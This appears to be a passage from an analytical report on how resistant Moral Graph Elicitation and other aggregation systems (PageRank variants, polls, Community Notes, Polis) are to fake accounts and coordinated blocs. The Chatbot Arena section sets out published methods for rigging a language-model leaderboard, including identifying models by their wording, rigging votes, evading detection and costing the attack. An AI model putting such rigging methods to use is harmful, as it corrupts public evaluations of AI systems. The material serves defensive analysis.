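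However, this would give small groups that block edges more power. If three recruits removed the only path from the card about independence, the shared card would also drop to zero. Farach-Colton and colleagues deal with missing paths by dropping trusted nodes until the remaining ones all lead to some common node. In MGE, this could let a campaign remove one side's starting point by blocking an edge.

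### Hitting time and MeritRank

Cards can also be ranked by hitting time, which measures how soon the walker first reaches a card and ignores later visits. This would remove the gain from link farms without deleting any edges. Farach-Colton and colleagues use the fact that a card's PageRank score is proportional to the expected number of visits between jumps. That number is the chance of reaching the card multiplied by the average number of visits once the walker reaches it. Links back to the boosters raise only the average number of visits, by the factor of 3.6, so they would not affect a ranking based on the chance of reaching the card.

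In a graph without loops, the walker can visit a card only once between jumps, so the two rankings agree. MGE would therefore benefit from the change only if the operator stopped deleting loops. Keeping them might be worthwhile, because a false edge could then no longer cause honest edges to be deleted. With scores based on first visits, every edge of a loop could stay, and returning to a card through the loop would not raise its score. But ranking by first visits from random starting points would not address the thin copies, because the walker could still start at any of them.

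MeritRank aims to limit, rather than eliminate, what an attacker can gain from fake accounts. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) describes it as three "decays" that one can add to existing ranking methods. Transitivity decay reduces credit as it passes along a chain, connectivity decay reduces credit for groups only narrowly connected to the rest of the graph, and epoch decay reduces credit over time. *Web3Recommend* (Madhwal and Pouwelse, 2023) adds these decays to a music recommender that starts its walks from the user asking for recommendations. Madhwal and Pouwelse report that the decays limited the influence of fake accounts without making the recommendations for genuine content much less relevant.

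Connectivity decay would sharply lower the scores of the campaign's cards, because few or no edges connect them to other values. But it would also lower the score of a card from someone with rare experience, which may have only one edge to the rest of the graph at first, and MGE is especially meant to find such values. Missing a good song by an unknown artist does little harm in a music recommender, but a moral graph that discounts unusual values loses much of its advantage over a vote.

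The table compares the main methods on the same contest. The campaign's card has four thin copies pointing to it, and the honest card is at the top of a two-step chain. Where a method needs trusted cards, the first is the lowest card in the honest chain and the second is another card one step below the honest card. The first three rows give scores as multiples of the basic score, and the others give the share of the walker's time before rescaling.

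| Method | Campaign's card | Honest card | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 4.40 | 2.57 | Campaign |
| LeaderRank | 4.00 | 2.75 | Campaign |
| First visits from random starting points | 4.40 | 2.57 | Campaign |
| Personalised PageRank from one trusted card | 0 | 0.72 | Honest |
| Minimum over two trusted cards | 0 | 0.72 | Honest |

The result here depends on which cards the operator trusts as starting points. The example assumes that the operator happened to trust cards below the honest one. If the operator had trusted one of the thin copies, the campaign's card would have won under personalised PageRank, with 85% of the walker's time.

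### Who would choose the trusted cards

On the web, a trusted site is one that no spammer controls, and a person can usually check this by looking at the site. Adalı and colleagues mention earlier work that started from sites chosen by hand for this reason. Trust in a values card is harder to define because a card has no owner. It could mean that a sincere participant contributed the card, or that the value itself is a good place to start.

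If trusting a card means judging its value to be good, whoever chooses the trusted cards has a great deal of control over the result. If the ranking started from "Religious Adherence", for example, "Informed Autonomy" would get no score unless some path led to it. Farach-Colton and colleagues note that the only rankings completely immune to spam are those that give scores to trusted nodes alone. In MGE, this would amount to a committee choosing the values, which would make the graph unnecessary.

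If the operator chooses the starting card, the repair protects the graph against outsiders by giving more power to the party that already chooses the model, prompts and thresholds. An operator who wanted a particular card to win could find a starting card that leads to it, and the choice would look harmless because the two cards need not be similar.

Each side of a dispute could nominate its own starting card, and each card's final score would be the lowest it gets from any of those starting points. This is fairer, but a group could nominate a card whose only path leads to its favourite value. If the other side's card also leads to that value, it wins. Otherwise no card gets a score, and the rule for breaking deadlocks decides the result. The groups would have to nominate their cards before anyone voted on the edges, so that they could not plan the paths.

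Trusting people instead of values avoids most of these problems. The operator could invite a random sample, let anyone else take part too, and allow the walker to start only at cards that invited participants had described. A fake card would then have no starting score to pass on. If nobody in the sample had described any of the campaign's five cards, and no other card led to them, the thoughtful card would drop from 4.40b to zero. Unusual values from outside the sample could still rise if participants judged them wiser than a card the walker could reach.

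The invited participants would also have to decide the edges, or at least those that lead out of their own cards. Otherwise a campaign could create one false edge from a trusted card to its own card and gain score through it. The operator would have to decide whether a card that fifty invited people described should be a more frequent starting point than a card that only one described. Equal starting points keep MGE's rule that numbers alone give a value no weight, but then a single bribed or careless participant could make a weak card trusted. Weighting by numbers would make that participant matter much less, but it would bring a head count back into a method designed to do without one.

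## How voting, bridging and pairwise ranking fare under attack

The 2023 trial did not test MGE or voting under attack, but other researchers have tested voting systems by adding rigged votes to real or simulated records. Their results show what a fair comparison of the two would involve. Of the votes they studied, those that rank chatbots are the most similar to MGE's wisdom votes.

### Open polls

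In an ordinary vote, a fake account counts as much as a real one. If 240 of 500 people approve a statement, an attacker needs 21 extra accounts to give it a majority. If only 150 approve, the attacker needs 201. In approval voting, where people can support as many options as they like, each extra ballot closes the gap between two options by at most one vote. An operator who can estimate the number of fake accounts can therefore estimate the largest shift they could have caused in the vote.

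The TIME 100 poll of 2009 failed because one person could vote thousands of times. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, wanted its founder, Christopher Poole, to be named the world's most influential person. They wrote programs that voted candidates up or down as often as 100 times a minute, according to The Post Athens, a student newspaper. Poole won under his online name, moot. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) pointed out that the first letters of the top 21 names spelled "Marblecake, also the game", so the attackers controlled the order of 21 places as well as the winner. TIME said that its technical team had stopped several attempts. The poll is weak evidence about votes among verified people.

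Voting also has a simple defence against a limited number of fakes. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on votes in which the status quo stands unless a supermajority wants to change it. Let σ be the share of voters who are fake. If all the fakes and half of the real voters want a change, its share of the vote is

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

Fake voters can't impose a change that most real voters oppose if the threshold for passing it is just above the combined share of all the fake voters and half the real ones. If 10% of voters are fake, the threshold is just over 55%. Real voters who all agree can still reach a threshold set this way as long as fewer than a third of the voters are fake.

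MGE could use such a threshold for edges, treating a missing edge as the status quo. But the calculation holds for each pair of values only if the fakes are spread evenly across pairs, and recruits who all describe the same value would mostly vote on the same few pairs.

### How bridging discounts a bloc

Bridging systems reward support from people who usually disagree, so a large bloc with a single point of view gains little. X's Community Notes is the best-known example. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

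r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater is. The terms f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. X generally publishes a note only if this score exceeds 0.40. If a thousand people on one side rate a note as helpful, the product f_u × f_n accounts for most of their support and i_n stays low.

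Klingefjord and colleagues considered bridging and rejected it because they think it would settle on the middle of current opinion and miss the "forward edge" of moral learning. This objection is unrelated to security.

### Faking agreement across the divide

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaming Consensus* how a few accounts can imitate the disagreement that bridging looks for. An account's position on the scale depends on its ratings of earlier notes, which the attacker chooses. The attacker can therefore have some accounts vote like one side for a while and others like the opposite side. When they all rate the same note as helpful, the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

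The researchers simulated 100 such accounts using X's public data, with 100 earlier ratings each, and the accounts reached positions from −0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many added ratings would push each recent note over the threshold. Of the notes with below-median scores, 10.7% needed fewer than ten if attackers could occupy any position from −1 to 1, and 7.0% did if attackers were limited to the positions that the simulated accounts reached. Of all notes below the publication threshold, 27.2% needed fewer than ten ratings from those positions. But fewer than ten ratings could not publish any note that scored low enough for the algorithm to class it as not helpful. The attack works on borderline notes, much as a few false votes in MGE matter most on pairs that divide honest voters.

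Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30.50 per note, which covers ten phone-verified accounts at $3 a month and ten ratings at five cents each. The estimate leaves out the earlier ratings that give the accounts their positions. A hundred earlier ratings from each account, also at five cents each, would add $50, but the attacker could reuse the accounts.

They also found that a hostile rating can raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a line to the ratings plotted against those positions, and the note's score is the line's value at position zero. If everyone who liked the note sits at −0.5, a "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 makes the line steeper, which raises the note's score. Similarly, in MGE's PageRank, a new edge to an unrelated card can lower a leading card's score.

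The test covered only the core of the algorithm. It left out X's other safeguards, which look for accounts that rate the same notes together, check scores without the most active raters and require support from both sides. Nobody attacked the live service. A published note also attracts more ratings, which may lead to its removal. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in how secure it looks, but they published the weakness and helped to fix it.

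X now calculates a separate score from ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the overall score. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. MGE could let everyone vote on any story but withhold an edge if randomly assigned voters did not support it. Random assignment works much better with the million or so raters in X's data than with 500 participants. Even if the software assigned all their stories at random, 500 participants could give each of 100 pairs an average of only 15 votes.

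### Suppressing good notes

Attackers can also keep helpful notes from appearing. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, which let them set the true helpfulness of every note. Each run had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with the ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X.

When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters did not coordinate. The algorithm drops raters who disagree too often with its decisions, which removed most of the bad raters while they were few. Once they reached about 12%, they influenced the decisions so much that their ratings no longer seemed wrong.

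Coordinated raters who targeted helpful notes from only one side had to make up about 20% of the population to suppress them all, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from a particular side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Twelve percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 138,000 accounts, but in a trial of 500 people it would be only 60.

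Truong and colleagues also tested the algorithm without attackers, and it usually left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, so sparse ratings probably explain much of the difference. As with the minority veto in MGE, a strict publishing rule makes it easier to block something good than to promote something bad. The simulated raters' bias varied along a single scale, as the algorithm assumes, so the results may overstate how well it works.

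MGE has an advantage over Community Notes because each participant gets only three votes, whereas people on Community Notes can gain influence by rating more. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) removed the 10,000 most active raters from the data and found that many notes changed status, especially notes the algorithm had rated not helpful.

The drawback is that three votes give very little information about a participant. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes weighting each rater by the estimated quality of their ratings. The researchers corrupted between 1,000 and 100,000 of 172,780 active raters, making some vote by ideology, some at random and some always "helpful". In every run, a randomly chosen honest rater had at least a 95% chance of getting a higher weight than a randomly chosen corrupted one. The test had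 no coordinated attackers and relied on people with at least 50 past ratings. MGE would have to bring participants back many times to judge them this way.

### Polis

Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on Polis. Polis's Sybil resistance is "assumed, not demonstrated", as *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) says of the online deliberation system it proposes and tests on simulated voters.

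Polis groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that have support across the groups. An attacker can submit statements and choose which group an account joins by copying that group's votes. Suppose 300 people form groups of 200 and 100, and the platform scores each statement by multiplying the share of one group that supports it by the share of the other that does. A statement supported by 160 people in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one scores 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. Adding twenty fake supporters to the larger group would raise the score only to 0.25, while adding them to the smaller group would raise it to 0.33. Bridging prevents a majority from simply outvoting a minority, but it also gives attackers more reason to impersonate the minority.

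### Rigging Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site then gives each model a rating Q, chosen so that the predicted chance of model i beating model j best fits all the votes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q_i − Q_j)/s))

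The constant s sets the scale of the ratings. As in MGE, people judge pairs and a formula turns their judgements into a ranking.

An attacker on a voting-based leaderboard controls the question and the vote but not which models appear. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's answers, and these recognised a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attack by adding rigged votes to the leaderboard's past votes. The simulated attacker voted for the chosen model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise did not vote.

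| Move | Genuine votes involving the model | Rigged votes needed | Comparisons the attacker must request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The rigged votes amount to 3–16% of the model's genuine votes. Moving a low-ranked model takes fewer votes than moving a high-ranked one, because fewer people have judged the low-ranked model.

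The number of accounts depends on the defences. If the attacker needs N actions and the site allows m per account, the total cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account and a classifier that costs about $440. If the site limited each account to 100 comparisons, moving a model from fifth to first would require 2,060 accounts. If the site also rejected repeated questions, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each question at about $2.20, and the same move would cost more than $450,000. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, added further defences during the research and said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings.

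Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. But the formula fits all the ratings together, so an attacker can also help a model by voting on comparisons between other models, for example by voting against the model ranked just above it. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to raise a model, although their main tests used 20,000. With that many, their attack raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the chosen model's own comparisons. In a test where the chosen model never appeared, it still rose five or six places.

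The defences they tried helped only partly. A statistical test caught accounts with unusual voting patterns, but when the attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, it caught only 20% of the accounts, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Another filter threw out votes that strongly contradicted the past record, but the attacker's chosen model still rose at least six places. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the chosen model was not in the comparison. Publishing a slightly altered ranking would expose such copying but also mislead honest readers.

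These last two defences would be a poor fit for MGE. Altering the graph would undermine the public audits its designers want, and filtering out surprising votes would discard the unusual judgements the process is supposed to find.

Attackers can also manipulate which competitors enter. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies how far this "strategic nomination" can raise a model, and tests a count that gives less weight to wins over weak models. A campaign can use a similar trick by filling a moral graph with weak copies of its own value. PageRank gives less weight to edges from low-scoring cards, but enough weak copies can still put the campaign's card first.

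### The price of changing a result

Attacking MGE differs from attacking Chatbot Arena in several ways. Participants see the cards and their titles, so an attacker doesn't need a classifier to recognise the value they want to promote. But a false wisdom vote has no effect unless it changes whether an edge forms, while every vote on Chatbot Arena shifts the ratings a little. The attacker also has to complete an interview for every three votes. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on surveys cost $6.23 a run, so each wisdom vote would cost about $2.08, plus the cost of the account. This is roughly forty times the estimate for a rating on Community Notes.

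Each fake vote can also achieve much more in MGE, because a wisdom vote on one pair is an ordinary vote with very few voters. If 30% of ten honest judges support a move, five fake participants can give it a majority. In a yes-or-no vote among 500 people with the same 30% support, an attacker would need 201. If the price of an account is a, rigging the edge costs 5 × (a + $6.23) and rigging the large vote costs about 201 × a. The large vote is more expensive to rig if an account costs more than about 16 cents. At $3 an account, the edge would cost about $46 and the large vote $603.

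The comparison favours the large vote in some respects. Changing one edge may not change which card comes first, and the attacker has to be shown the right story. Few public processes put a single question to all their participants, and a vote on a hundred statements also spreads people thinly. But the result shows that an interview alone does not make MGE harder to rig than a vote. If 100 honest people judged each pair, the attacker would need 41 fakes, costing about $378. If all 500 judged the pair, the attacker would need 201 fakes and would also have to pay for their interviews, so MGE would cost more to rig than the vote.

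| System | Unit of influence | Cost of a fake unit | Effect of a small bloc | Operator's influence | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open poll | One vote | Almost nothing if nobody checks accounts | Equal to its size | Chooses the question and options | Arithmetic, with a documented case |
| Community Notes | One rating, discounted if the rater's position explains it | About $3 a month per account and $0.05 per rating | Fewer than ten ratings could publish 7% to 11% of below-median notes | Sets the threshold and safeguards and chooses whom to ask | Bloc effect measured in simulation on real data, costs estimated, operator's influence argued |
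| Polis | One vote within a group of similar voters | No measurement | Probably largest in the smallest group | Chooses the opening statements and the way of grouping people | Argued |
| Chatbot Arena | One vote on a pair of answers | $440 in total without defences, or about $2.20 per comparison if questions cannot repeat | 381 to 3,127 votes moved models four places | Chooses which models appear and how often, and filters votes | Bloc effect measured in simulation on real votes, costs estimated, operator's influence argued |
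| MGE | One interview, giving one card and three wisdom votes | No measurement; perhaps $6 plus an account | No measurement; perhaps five voters to add an edge and two or three to block one | No measurement; chooses the scenarios, model, prompts, stories, thresholds and ranking | Argued |

The MGE cells for the cost of a fake participant, the effect of a small bloc and the operator's influence are not based on measurements. The $6 cost comes from surveys, and the bloc sizes come from calculations that use about ten to fifteen votes per pair and assumed thresholds. There is not even a rough figure for the operator's influence, because nobody has run the same process with a different model or set of prompts.

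The effect of a small bloc would be the easiest to measure, because the test needs no new participants. Someone with the 2023 votes could add simulated ones, as Huang and Min and their colleagues did with Chatbot Arena's. This would show the fewest votes needed to create or remove each edge, and the fewest needed to change which card ranks first in each context.
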